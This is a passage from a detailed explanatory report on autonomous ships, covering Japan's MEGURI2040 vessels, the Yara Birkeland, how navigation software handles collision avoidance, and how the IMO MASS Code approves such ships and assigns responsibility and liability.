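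The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, funds MEGURI2040, the programme behind the ship. The foundation describes the ship as "Level 4", a level taken from the scale for self-driving cars. At this level the system operates without human intervention in a designated area, under certain conditions. According to a later progress report (The Nippon Foundation, 2026), the area might be a specific route or a mapped stretch of coast.

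ClassNK describes the ship's autonomy more cautiously, with the notation AUTO-Nav2(All). The "2" means conditional autonomy, in which a person monitors the system, and "All" means the approval covers every phase of the voyage from berth to berth (ClassNK, 2026). Riviera's *ClassNK awards first MASS notation to coastal container ship* adds that the crew can take control if problems arise.

*Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) gives the Genbu's current complement as eight or nine people. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) refers to the "actual crewless operations" of the Genbu and her sister vessels, so a reader could easily miss that the ship sails with a crew, even though her navigation system may be able to work without one.

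The ferry Olympia Dream Seto, another ship in the programme, carries up to 500 passengers and passed her inspection in December 2025. According to MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), her system detects other vessels, plans a route around them and moves the rudder. But for now, seafarers are always aboard to handle the radio and watch for the lights and shapes that show a vessel is, for example, fishing, towing or unable to manoeuvre.

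The COLREGs assign different duties to different kinds of vessel, so a system that sees a boat but cannot read its signals may be unable to determine which rule applies. The Genbu may need less help reading signals than the ferry does, because its equipment is different.

### Whether the officer approves or only watches

It is harder to establish what happens on these ships if the officer does nothing. MLIT's *システムと人の役割分担と労働負荷について*, a set of slides on how people and systems share the work, illustrates a watch on an autonomous ship. The officer monitors the system's detection of other ships, then approves or rejects its judgement that the ship must give way, its new route and its steering. If the officer rejects a decision, they go back to the ordinary work of navigation.

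The slides do not specify what the system does if the officer neither approves nor rejects. If the system waits, the ship is AI-lite on the first test, and Bureau Veritas would rate her A2. If the system goes ahead, she has a full AI captain and would rate A3. Riviera describes the system as navigating while the crew can step in, which fits the second reading better. If that reading is right, the Genbu works like the Prism Courage, where the software decides and the crew catches its failures.

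The ministry expects officers to do less looking out, radar checking and steering, but more monitoring and deciding whether to approve proposals. It wants to measure whether their total work goes up or down. An officer who has to check every proposal against the view from the window may save little work.

### How the Japanese ships have performed

Four MEGURI2040 ships had passed the ministry's inspection by 25 March 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) also reports a test in which staff ashore supported several of them at once. The programme has a permanent shore centre and a second in a trailer, which staff can tow to safety in a natural disaster. These centres can plan routes and monitor engines, work that crews used to do on board.

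An August update on the four ships (The Nippon Foundation, 2026) covers their certificates, routes and shore support but gives no figures for how well the software navigates. For the Genbu, the most useful data would be the share of each voyage that the system steered, how often the crew took over and why. Its certificate covers the whole voyage, but the crew may not use the system for all of it. Science Japan, a science news service, reported that the ferry's operator intended to make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew the system better.

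The Hokuren Maru No. 2, another of the four, carries milk and other farm products between Hokkaido and Hitachi, on a route with fog and many fishing boats. Her operators report an average "operational rate" of 96% in their first tests, according to The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation*. If that is a share of distance, people steered about 64 of the 1,600 kilometres of a round trip. The rate measures how much the system was in use, not whether its decisions were good, and the remaining 4% could include the hardest encounters. The operators have since improved the system, so the figure may be out of date.

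The ministry is also collecting evidence on how crew workload changes in trials aboard real autonomous ships, with an interim report scheduled for 5 August 2026, according to MLIT's *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026). The study should help show whether supervising is easier than navigating. It will not be enough on its own to show whether the ships are safer, because that requires comparing close encounters with and without the system.

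### Yara Birkeland and the missed timetable

The Yara Birkeland's backers, unlike the Genbu's, promised to remove her crew by a particular date. When the fertiliser company Yara and the technology group Kongsberg announced the Norwegian container ship in 2017, they planned to sail her with a crew from 2018, move to remote operation in 2019 and have her capable of full autonomy from 2020. She did not enter commercial service until 2022, and the company then allowed two more years of trials before autonomous operation.

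Both dates had arrived or passed when GAO reported in 2024 on the three-person crew described earlier. By then the company was aiming for a crew of two, a much more modest goal than the original plan. The Norwegian crewing rules it cites reflect what a regulator thinks the technology can safely do, so it is hard to separate a legal delay from a technical one.

On that evidence, the Yara Birkeland is still AI-lite on the second test, and her result on the first is unclear. Her short, fixed route in sheltered water should be one of the easier ones to automate, so four years of delay there is a reason to treat other companies' dates for crewless cargo ships with caution.

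### Survey vessels under shore supervision

Small survey boats have made more progress in operating without a crew aboard. XOCEAN's boats, for example, map the seabed with nobody on them. A survey boat typically runs long, parallel lines while its sonar records the depth. Software can hold the boat on each line, and a pilot ashore decides how to avoid other traffic, with help from Guardian Vision.

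These boats show that a commercial vessel can work without a crew, but they are weaker evidence about AI captains. They remain AI-lite as long as the pilot decides how to avoid collisions and catches failures. Ingenia makes a similar distinction for ocean crossings, noting that uncrewed vessels had crossed the Atlantic by 2021, but with pilots steering them from a command centre.

Size is part of the reason small boats went first. The energy in a collision grows with a vessel's mass and with the square of its speed:

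**E = ½mv².**

The five-ton Mayflower has about 66,000 joules of kinetic energy at 10 knots. A loaded coastal ship of 10,000 tonnes has about 300 million at 15 knots, or roughly 4,500 times as much. A small boat can still kill a swimmer or sink a dinghy, and another vessel can be damaged by swerving to avoid it. But the small boat's owner can accept a level of reliability that would be reckless on a container ship. A small boat is also fairly easy to recover when it breaks down near the coast.

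### Whether any vessel has run unsupervised

Every cargo ship and ferry described here (the Genbu, the Olympia Dream Seto, the Prism Courage and the Yara Birkeland) had people aboard who could take over, and the survey boats have pilots.

The Mayflower came closer, because whenever her satellite link was down, nobody could supervise her and the software had to run the ship alone. It is not clear how long these gaps lasted in 2022 or whether she met another vessel during one. She had no crew aboard, but over the voyage as a whole, people followed her progress and made the most important decisions about where she should go.

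The best candidate for a vessel where AI decides is an autonomous craft less than two metres long that, according to Ingenia, travelled from Canada to Ireland in 2018. Such a craft can reach its destination by following a course and being lucky with traffic, so its voyage is weak evidence that software can keep a proper lookout, the part of a captain's job that matters most to everyone else at sea.

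### Small objects

Scott's team gave particular attention to what it calls "low observable marine objects", such as lobster pots and floating debris. These are difficult to detect because they take up so little of a camera's picture. If six cameras divide the horizon equally, each covers 60 degrees. With a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a buoy half a metre across takes up about two pixels at 500 metres and nine at 100 metres. At 6.8 knots, the Mayflower would reach the buoy in 143 seconds from the first distance and 29 seconds from the second. The software must either decide from two pixels or wait until it has very little time. Waves, glare and darkness make this harder.

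A better camera or a narrower field of view helps, but the team then needs more cameras or has to point them at the right place. The buoy hardly matters to a large ship, but an unlit rowing boat can be just as hard to detect, and missing it could kill someone.

False alarms are also dangerous, because a system that turns for every patch of foam will wander across other vessels' paths. Orca AI's trial had no separate recall figure for small craft, and this gap would matter more on a ship where no officer was watching the same water.

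### Several ships at once

The COLREGs assign duties to pairs of ships, as Scott pointed out. A third ship can make those duties conflict. In the earlier crossing, ship A heads north and ship B approaches from the east, on A's starboard side. Suppose a third ship, C, approaches from the west at the same speed and will reach the same point at the same time.

A must give way to B but hold its course for C, because C has A on its starboard side and has to keep clear. B should hold its course for A but turn to starboard for C, because B and C are meeting head-on. Software that applies the rules pair by pair will give A and B two contradictory instructions each.

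If all three turn well to starboard in good time, they pass clear of one another. A human officer would probably see this quickly and not worry much about the duty to hold course. A programmer has to decide in advance that avoiding B takes priority, and then check that this priority does not cause a bad turn in some other arrangement of ships. The number of pairs also grows quickly, since n ships form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three ships form 3 pairs, and eight form 28.

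Japan tests for this directly. Slides from the Japan Ship Technology Research Association describe the ministry's method, which tests a collision-avoidance planner in basic and intermediate scenarios, then in scenarios from real waters and past accidents. One real-water example has an 80-metre container ship among seven others, from 70 to 190 metres long. This is a much harder test than a series of two-ship encounters. But the example uses AIS data and includes only tankers and cargo ships. It leaves out the small boats without AIS that are hardest to detect, so a planner could pass and still depend on sensors that miss a fishing boat.

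### Good seamanship

The COLREGs are not meant to cover every situation. They require a vessel to take any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" demands, and to show due regard for good seamanship when acting to avoid a collision. They also allow it to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. An experienced officer may slow down before anyone has a duty to give way because a group of fishing boats looks likely to turn, a decision that no single measurement triggers.

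Wärtsilä's AIM turns seamanship into numbers, such as a minimum passing distance. This makes the software predictable, but half a mile may be more than a ship needs in a harbour approach and too little in a storm. The Mayflower team instead asked master mariners to check the written rules. That works for rules the mariners can put into words, but some of what they know may only occur to them when they see a particular situation.

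The Japanese method deals with this by having experts judge the planner's behaviour. They first review the simulated manoeuvres on paper. If they still have doubts, they watch the manoeuvres in a ship-handling simulator that recreates the view from the bridge. A planner that fails goes back to its developer. Expert judgement seems the right standard for a rule that refers to the practice of seamen, but experts can watch only a limited number of encounters and may disagree about the difficult ones.

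Seamanship also includes talking to other ships. An officer who is unsure what another vessel will do may call it on the radio, although a misunderstanding over the radio can itself cause a collision. On the Olympia Dream Seto, people still do this job. The Mayflower was to use a customised AIS message, special lights and signs to warn other ships that she had no crew. Such a warning lets other captains keep well away, but it doesn't give them a way to ask what the ship will do.

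### Knowing when the software is unsure

All these problems would be less serious if the software could recognise a difficult situation and call a person. Murray, Rødseth and their SINTEF colleagues argue in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that nobody can yet measure an AI system's uncertainty well enough for this. An image-recognition model does produce a confidence score, but the score is useful only if it is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the objects labelled with 90% confidence are labelled correctly. A model that is well calibrated on familiar images may still assign high confidence to a wrong answer when the image contains something new.

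A statistical method called conformal prediction offers a partial answer. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 encounters in which software predicted another ship's position ten minutes ahead. They rank the 99 errors from smallest to largest and find that the 95th is 0.4 miles. For the next encounter, they draw a circle with a 0.4-mile radius around the predicted position. The ship will be inside it with a probability of at least 95%, however poor the software is, though worse software produces a larger circle. The planner can then choose a course that avoids the whole circle.

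Lindemann and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* to plan safe paths for robots among moving agents. Their work came after the SINTEF paper and answers part of its objection by attaching a real probability to a prediction. However, it was not about ships, and the guarantee has two limits that matter at sea.

The guarantee holds only if the new encounter resembles the recorded ones, so calibrating a model in open water does not guarantee its performance in a strait full of ferries. Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the robot's movements do not change how others behave, but a ship's turn often makes another ship respond. The guarantee requires more data when the acceptable risk is lower. Engineers need at least 19 recorded encounters for a 95% guarantee and at least 999 for a 99.9% guarantee, all from similar conditions.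 SINTEF's argument therefore still holds for the rare and unfamiliar situations in which a call for help matters most.

### Lost communications and the option of stopping

Software that can detect when it needs help still needs a working link to reach someone. If a boat steered by a pilot on shore loses its link, it also loses the person making the decisions, so it needs a preset response, such as holding position until the link returns. A ship with a full AI captain can carry on without the link, as the Mayflower's designers intended, but the AI can't get a second opinion from a person.

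Her last resort was also to stop. Stanford-Clark told Ingenia that the ship could halt and take time to assess the situation, and that "in almost all situations, a crash is avoidable". This is sensible for a small, stable boat in open ocean, but it relies on others seeing her. Her radar had a range of 2.5 nautical miles. A ship approaching at 20 knots covers that in seven and a half minutes, and a 15-metre boat with no engine power cannot get out of the way. AIS would usually give more warning if both vessels were transmitting and somebody on the other bridge was paying attention.

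Stopping is a worse option for the Genbu, because a 135-metre ship takes time to stop and may block a busy channel. The Genbu has a crew aboard, so it can usually hand control to an officer instead. A crewless ship on the same route would need a fallback for each part of the voyage, perhaps anchoring in one place and heading for open water in another.

### Faults that need hands aboard

People in the Azores repaired the Mayflower's generator, which better navigation could not have done. On a larger ship, the most urgent problem of this kind is a fire, and the Genbu's project has tested what happens when there are fewer people to fight one.

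On 29 October 2025, while the ship lay at a quay in Tokuyama, six people practised the response to an engine-room fire. The planners had chosen six as a possible future crew size. The crew aimed to release carbon dioxide into the engine room within ten minutes of the alarm. First, they had to confirm the fire, operate an emergency shut-off, and close the doors and ventilation dampers. They also had to account for everyone before releasing the gas, because it can suffocate anyone left inside.

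According to Sakurai's Japanese slides, the crew finished the basic drill in 7 minutes 27 seconds, and then in 7 minutes 28 seconds with stricter checks. For a third run, the organisers added an injured first engineer who could not be reached, and the crew took 11 minutes 32 seconds. The log also records no roll call and no clear order before the release. Five people had to search for and look after their colleague while doing his job as well as their own, and the chain of command became confused.

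Three runs on one day, on a ship that was not at sea and with a crew that knew a drill was coming, cannot establish a safe crew size. But the difference between the runs is large enough to take seriously, and it has little to do with AI. Navigation software could keep the ship clear of traffic while the officer of the watch closes dampers, but it cannot do physical work such as carrying an injured engineer out of the engine room.

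Sakurai suggests that equipment may have to take over some of this work, and that a fully crewless ship may need further systems that do not depend on people. Such a ship would be simpler in one respect, because it could release the gas at once without counting anybody. The difficult stage may come earlier, when the crew is too small to handle two emergencies at once but could still be hurt.

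## Approval and responsibility at each stage

A merchant ship needs approval from its flag state, the country that registers it, before it can trade internationally. Until 2026, flag states had no international code for judging autonomous ships. They relied on interim guidelines for trials, a general procedure for approving alternative designs, and their own rules. In May 2026 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The code is voluntary, and the committee invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026.

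### Which ships the Code covers

The Code, reproduced in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), applies to cargo ships covered by the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. *MASS Code*, an article from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, explains that in practice this means cargo ships of more than 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The Code excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) reports that it also excludes passenger ships, at least until the voluntary phase has produced some experience.

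Most of the vessels described so far therefore fall outside the Code. The Mayflower and the survey boats are too small, although the committee invited governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The Olympia Dream Seto carries passengers, and the Genbu and the Yara Birkeland each carry cargo within one country. The Prism Courage, an ocean-going gas carrier, is the clearest candidate for coverage.

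To fall under the Code, a ship must meet the size and route criteria and have autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces work the crew would otherwise do. Under IMO's preamble, "enhanced automation" alone does not make a ship a MASS. The ship's flag state must also conclude that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient for it.

The word "augments" makes the lower boundary unclear. The Code defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out, the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. On a literal reading, a camera system that finds boats by itself is autonomous for that task, even if an officer makes every decision. Flag states will probably leave such ships under the ordinary rules, because the officer still keeps the lookout those rules require. If the owner wants to leave the bridge empty,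 as in the Polaris study, the ordinary rules no longer fit and the Code becomes useful.

### Goals and instructions

A prescriptive rule specifies the equipment or method a ship must use, while a goal-based rule specifies the result and leaves the designer to show how the ship will achieve it.

The Code's chapter on fire, for example, sets the goal that fire-safety systems should be effective. A functional requirement under that goal is to have some means to detect, confirm and locate a fire. One of the "expected performances" under that requirement is that the means of detection and the means of confirmation should be independent. A designer could use a smoke detector and a thermal camera, or some other pair, as long as the failure of one does not disable the other.

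According to IMO's report of the session, the first two parts of the framework, which include certificates, approval and crewing, are prescriptive, and only the third part, on specific functions such as navigation and fire protection, is goal-based. IMO's announcement was less exact and called the whole framework goal-based (IMO, 2026).

Panos Stavrakakis, a captain who co-chairs IMarEST's group on autonomous ships, argues that prescriptive rules "can be a huge barrier for efficiency and safety". Morgan adds that a prescriptive code written now could be obsolete before it became binding. Both points are reasonable because the technology is changing so quickly.

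The Code leaves the flag state to decide what is good enough. It says decisions to change course or speed should be "timely" and within safe operating limits, but gives no distance or time. Its general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which it doesn't quantify either. Two flag states could approve quite different margins for the same software, and owners can choose where to register their ships.

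Some of the requirements are fairly concrete, even so:

- The controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system they override.
- After a fire in any one compartment that is directly linked to the ship's control, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state.
- The master still has a duty to help people in distress. Rescue equipment should therefore work without a crew, and anyone the ship picks up should be able to talk to the remote operations centre.
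- The ship should keep data on its automated decisions for at least 30 days.
- Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions for which its designers built it.

The last of these requirements may be the hardest to meet. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues doubted that anyone can yet measure an AI system's uncertainty well enough, and the Code does not explain how a designer should prove compliance.

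### Functions and modes in place of degrees

The Code does not define or use the four degrees of autonomy from the IMO's earlier review, though it keeps that review's definition of a MASS, which includes the phrase "to a varying degree". Morgan lists the four degrees and writes that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy". This is true only in the sense that ships of all four kinds can come under it.

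IMO's Code classifies each function by its mode of operation: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. The mode can change during a voyage. A document called the MASS Record, which accompanies the ship's certificate, sets out who performs each function in each phase of the voyage, who supervises it and where they are. For the hypothetical cargo ship from the earlier sections, part of the record might look like this:

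| Phase | Function | Mode | Who performs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Avoiding collisions | Autonomous, crew aboard | Software on the ship | Operator ashore, with an officer on call aboard |
| Strait | Avoiding collisions | Conventional | Officer on the bridge | Master aboard |
| Harbour approach | Following the route | Remotely operated, crew aboard | Operator ashore | Master aboard |

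This answers the main criticism of the degrees, because the people's location and the software's authority have separate columns. It also nearly meets both tests in the first section, since the record shows whether software or a person makes a decision and who is supposed to notice a mistake. The record does not by itself show whether the software waits for approval, so the entry for an adviser that steers after an officer presses a button would need careful wording.

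The Code divides navigation into four parts: planning the voyage, staying aware of the situation, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship has to meet the special requirements only for the parts that are automated or remotely controlled. An owner can therefore seek approval for an electronic lookout first and for automatic collision avoidance later.

### The remote operations centre

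A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. The record that accompanies it describes the data link and any limits on the centre's work. Each ship also needs a document setting the minimum number of people for safe operation from the centre. A centre that runs several ships needs a plan for sharing out its watches, and every flag state that issued one of these staffing documents has to approve the plan.

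Under IMO's Code, only one location should control a ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore should both show which one has control. A failure at the remote operations centre should not endanger the ship. If intruders get into the centre's systems, a separate mechanism should cut the centre's communications. The ship should then enter a fallback state unless another secure location can take control.

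Remote operators need at least the qualifications that STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires for the same work at sea. STCW also requires the officer of the watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom. The Code lets a flag state treat a centre ashore as such a location.

IMO's report records that one delegation objected, saying that there was too little experience of these centres to decide the matter and that the Code should not change binding rules on watchkeeping. The working group kept the wording. This is convenient for owners, but the Code is voluntary and supports a generous reading of a binding treaty. Another country need not accept that reading when the ship enters its port.

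### From concept to certificate

IMO divides approval into five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing, final approval and operation. The steps can overlap, and the applicant revises the documents along the way. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical cargo ship wants to leave the bridge empty at night on the open sea.

The owner starts with a concept of operations, which describes the ship, what the software will do and how people will supervise it. An early risk assessment identifies the functions that matter most for safety. The owner and the flag state also begin an "approval basis", the list of requirements the ship must eventually meet.

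The concept includes the operational envelope, which under the Code also covers the data link. The Code's model limit for traffic is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and the owner proposes X.

The flag state then needs a fuller hazard analysis, a summary of which tasks people and software perform, and a list of the existing rules the ship departs from. The task summary should let the flag state judge the operators' workload both in emergencies and on quiet nights. The owner also writes a test plan, which should cover wrong and unexpected inputs, including those that arrive in an unusual order or at a bad moment.

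Simulation normally comes before the trial at sea. It can test the software in thousands of encounters that would be dangerous or slow to arrange with real ships, but the Code does not allow it to replace full-scale testing.

For the sea trial, the flag state can issue a provisional certificate that limits the ship to a set period and area. The ship can start operating during the trial, with extra safeguards. An obvious safeguard is to keep an officer on the bridge while the software steers. Some delegates had been unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue this certificate. The adopted text makes the flag state responsible, though one country restated its right to regulate the entry of such ships into its waters.

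If the tests meet the approval basis, surveyors inspect the ship and its links to the centre, and the flag state or a classification society acting for it issues the full certificate. Surveyors then return at least once a year.

Widening the approval requires repeating part of the process. If the owner later wants to leave the bridge empty by day in busier water, the concept changes, and the analysts have to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. Assigning a second ship to the same shore operator can also reopen the approval. A software update that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can require a new survey.

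The Code's rules for withdrawing approval are less developed than its rules for granting it. A certificate lapses if the owner misses a survey, if nobody endorses it when required, or if the ship changes flag. Repeated bad navigation decisions are not listed as grounds for lapse. A serious failure leads to repairs and another survey, but it seems to be up to the flag state whether to suspend a ship that keeps passing too close to others.

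### RBAT, applied to one task

The Code lists the risk-based assessment tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency, as one method for analysing hazards. RBAT has five parts. Analysts describe how the ship uses automation, look for what could go wrong, identify the defences, evaluate the remaining risk and add controls where that risk is too high. The Code's own requirements for a risk assessment follow nearly the same order.

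One task on the hypothetical ship is avoiding small boats at night with the bridge empty. In the first part, the analysts record that software detects the boats, chooses the manoeuvre and steers, while an officer is on call in a cabin.

In the second part, they ask how each action could fail and what the worst result would be. For example, the radar might stop working, or all the sensors might work but the software might not recognise an unlit wooden boat. Either failure could end in a collision that kills the people in the boat.

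The third part looks at the defences against each failure:

| Defence | The radar stops working | The software misses the boat |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm calls the officer | Works if the officer arrives in time | Stays silent, because the software sees no problem |
| The ship enters a fallback state | Works if the officer does not answer | Does not start, for the same reason |
| A second detector with separate software | May find the boat | May find the boat |

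The fourth part of RBAT weighs the severity of the worst outcome against the effectiveness of the defences. This avoids estimating how often new software will fail, which nobody can do well. The ship has several defences against a broken radar, but its only defence against failing to detect the boat is the second detector, if the designers fitted one. Counting the safety features on board would not reveal this difference.

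The fifth part is to reduce the risk. The owner could fit the second detector, keep an officer on the bridge wherever small boats are likely, or remove those waters from the envelope. The analysts then go through the task again, because a new defence may share a weakness with an old one. For instance, glare can hide a boat from two cameras on the same mast.

The method depends on someone thinking of the missed boat and judging how effective each defence is. The Code calls for analysts with relevant expertise but lets the flag state decide what counts as relevant. It also lists STPA, a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding accidents that can happen when every part works as designed. STPA might identify a case in which the software hands over control while the officer believes the software still has it.

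### What clean voyages prove

An owner's good record at sea is a poor substitute for much of this analysis, because serious accidents are so rare that the record proves very little about them.

The rule of thumb applied earlier to the Mayflower's encounters shows why. Suppose a ship has the same probability p of a serious accident on each voyage, and the voyages are independent. The probability of n voyages without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

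**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.**

After 300 voyages without an accident, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1% per voyage. A higher rate would have produced at least one accident more than 95% of the time. The trial has therefore ruled out only rates that no owner would accept anyway. The last column below assumes that a ship makes 100 voyages a year.

| Clean voyages | Accident rate that the trial rules out | Time for one ship |
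|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 1 in 10 | 4 months |
| 300 | Above about 1 in 100 | 3 years |
| 3,000 | Above about 1 in 1,000 | 30 years |
| 30,000 | Above about 1 in 10,000 | 300 years |

Suppose conventional ships on a route have one serious collision in 10,000 voyages (an invented figure). An autonomous ship that was just as safe would complete a trial of 300 voyages without a collision 97% of the time. A ship ten times as dangerous would do so 74% of the time. A trial without a collision is only about 1.3 times as likely for the safe ship as for the dangerous one, so it should hardly change a regulator's opinion of the ship's safety.

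After a single accident, the owner would also need many more voyages to show that the ship is safe enough. With one accident in 30,000 voyages, the upper bound on the accident rate is about 4.7 ÷ 30,000, or roughly 1 in 6,300.

A fleet collects evidence faster than a single ship. A hundred ships with the same software could make 30,000 voyages in three years, but after a major update, the earlier voyages are evidence about a different product. The voyages also may not be independent, since ships that repeat one quiet route keep meeting the same easy situations.

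Trials measure common events much better than rare ones. Three hundred voyages might include thousands of encounters with other vessels, enough to show how often the software passes too close or a person takes over. Regulators still have to infer the risk of rare events from these common ones, with help from simulation and hazard analysis. Their inference may be well supported, but the trials will not have shown directly that the ship is safe.

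### The trial phase and the binding code

The IMO plans to collect such evidence in an "experience-building phase" before it makes the Code binding. The committee agreed in May 2026 to establish this phase, but according to the IMO's report, the working group ran out of time to discuss how it would work. Provisional tasks for the next session, due in December 2026, include designing the phase, a reporting form and a shared store of data.

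Japan has proposed a standard form with three categories of feedback. South Korea suggests three stages, modelled on an earlier trial phase for the treaty on ships' ballast water. One Sea, an industry association, wants standard data and strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against making the reports burdensome, particularly for developing countries with few specialists.

A common reporting format matters because, given the arithmetic above, no single ship, and probably no single country, will have enough voyages to support many conclusions on its own. The reports would need to include takeovers, close encounters and distance sailed under software control, as well as accidents. Owners can already use the Code, so the first ships may operate for months before anyone has agreed what they should report.

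According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, work on the binding version is due in 2028. The committee expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations thought this timetable was unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it could revisit.

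Those delegations have a point, because if the committee settles the reporting format in December 2026 and drafting starts in 2028, the drafters may have little more than a year of comparable data. That much data could show which requirements are unclear or impractical, but it would be far too little to measure how often rare accidents happen.

### The master's responsibility

Every ship under the Code should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and in every mode. The "full AI captain" is therefore not legally a captain. It can make navigation decisions, but a person holds command, must have the means to intervene and must approve the voyage plan before the software uses it.

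IMO's text allows the master to be ashore only if there are no "crew or persons on board". An owner who moves the navigators to a shore centre but keeps two engineers on the ship would still need a master on board. Read literally, the rule would even require this when a crewless ship rescues someone from the water, which can hardly be the intention.

Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. A master needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The Code does not expressly prohibit one person from being master of several ships at once, and it expects the master to receive alerts at all times. Having one master for several ships would be hardest to defend if two of them had an emergency in the same hour.

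What investigators would ask after a collision changes with the stage of automation:

| Arrangement | Who makes the decision | Where the master is | Likely questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises an officer | Officer | Aboard | Did the officer keep a proper lookout and respond sensibly to warnings? |
| Software steers, officer watches | Software | Aboard | Was the ship inside its envelope, and could the officer have stepped in? |
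| Operator ashore steers | Operator | Aboard if anyone else is, otherwise ashore or aboard | Did the operator have enough information and a working link? |
| Software steers, nobody aboard | Software | Ashore | Were the limits sound, did an alert arrive in time, and was the software defective? |

### Decisions too fast to check

People disagree about whether a master can fairly be held responsible for what software decides. Those who want to keep the master responsible can point to ordinary ships, where the master is responsible even while asleep, and relies on officers who have standing orders and are expected to call when in doubt. On this view, software is one more subordinate. Keeping a named person in charge also gives the company a reason to appoint someone competent and equip them properly.

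Critics can reply that an officer understands the orders, can explain a decision afterwards and usually knows when to be worried. Software may fail without warning. A master who could not have known or acted in time is responsible only in name, and takes the blame for a system they hardly controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

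The strength of this objection at sea depends on what the master has to check. Nobody can review 86,400 course calculations a day, which is what the software produces if it recalculates the ship's course every second. But it may make only 20 avoiding manoeuvres a day. An operator with six ships would then have 120 to check, which at three minutes each is six hours' work spread over a day of shared watches. Many manoeuvres also develop slowly. In the crossing described in the first section, the ships were half an hour from collision when they came into view.

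Late detections are the main difficulty. A ship at 15 knots covers 500 metres in about 65 seconds. If the software first detects a boat at that distance and the operator needs a minute to respond, only five seconds remain. The ship needs longer than that to turn, so the master is formally in charge of the decision but has no practical control over it.

Under IMO's Code, people should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. If regulators enforce this strictly, a ship that may meet such boats cannot rely on a distant master as its defence, and must slow down, detect them earlier or keep someone on the bridge. It then seems fair to hold the master responsible for choices such as speed and whether to leave the envelope, and the company and software maker responsible for what happens in the last minute. The Code's provision that software should be traceable to the organisations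 that develop, deploy or operate it gives some support to this division. But the Code does not specify how to divide responsibility, and the committee decided that separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks were unnecessary for now.

### Who pays

Being responsible for a ship is different from having to pay for damage it causes, which usually falls to the shipowner and its insurers. The Code does not settle who pays. During the debate, one country wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for highly autonomous ships. The adopted preamble does not mention liability.

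Collision claims still depend mostly on fault. When two ships collide, each owner normally pays in proportion to its ship's share of the blame, and an owner answers for the negligence of its crew. With a full AI captain, the claimant may have to show that someone other than the crew was at fault, perhaps an owner who used the software outside its operating limits or a developer who tested it badly. If everyone took reasonable care and the software still made a mistake, the claimant might get nothing.

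Strict liability would close that gap, and it already applies to shipowners for oil pollution. The argument against it is that the owner of an autonomous ship would pay for accidents that the owner of a crewed ship would not. That could discourage owners from buying software even where it made ships safer.

Many contracts for carrying goods by sea follow the Hague-Visby Rules, which require the carrier to use due diligence, before and at the start of the voyage, to make the ship seaworthy and to crew and equip it properly. The rules also excuse the carrier from paying for cargo lost through navigational mistakes by the master, crew, pilot or the carrier's other servants.

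If an officer misjudges a crossing and the collision ruins the cargo, the carrier can often use the officer's error as a defence. If software makes the same mistake, that defence is doubtful, because a program may not count as anyone's servant. The flaw in the software was probably also there when the ship left port, so the cargo owner can argue that the ship was unseaworthy from the start.

English case law partly supports this argument. In 2021, in a case about the container ship CMA CGM Libra, the UK Supreme Court held that a defective passage plan had made the ship unseaworthy, even though preparing the plan was the crew's job. Defective navigation software is arguably a similar fault. In an older case about the Muncaster Castle, the House of Lords held a carrier liable for careless work by an outside repair firm. A carrier may therefore be liable for defective software even if it bought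 the software from a reputable supplier. A MASS certificate would help to show due diligence but probably would not be conclusive.

A faulty update sent mid-voyage would be harder to classify, because the duty of seaworthiness applies only up to the start of the voyage. The carrier would still have a duty to look after the cargo throughout the voyage. Courts have yet to decide how these rules apply to an AI captain, so owners, insurers and software makers have good reason to divide the risk by contract.

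### National rules: the case of Japan

National approval will remain important even after the Code becomes binding, because SOLAS generally leaves the rules for domestic voyages to each country. Japan approved the Genbu and the three other MEGURI2040 ships before the Code existed.

Japan's approach is broader than the Code in that it includes a passenger ferry. It is also more specific about navigation, because the transport ministry has its own test scenarios for collision-avoidance software. Under the Code, the applicant proposes scenarios in a test plan and the flag state approves them. Japanese developers therefore have a better idea of what the examination will contain, but less freedom to propose its contents.

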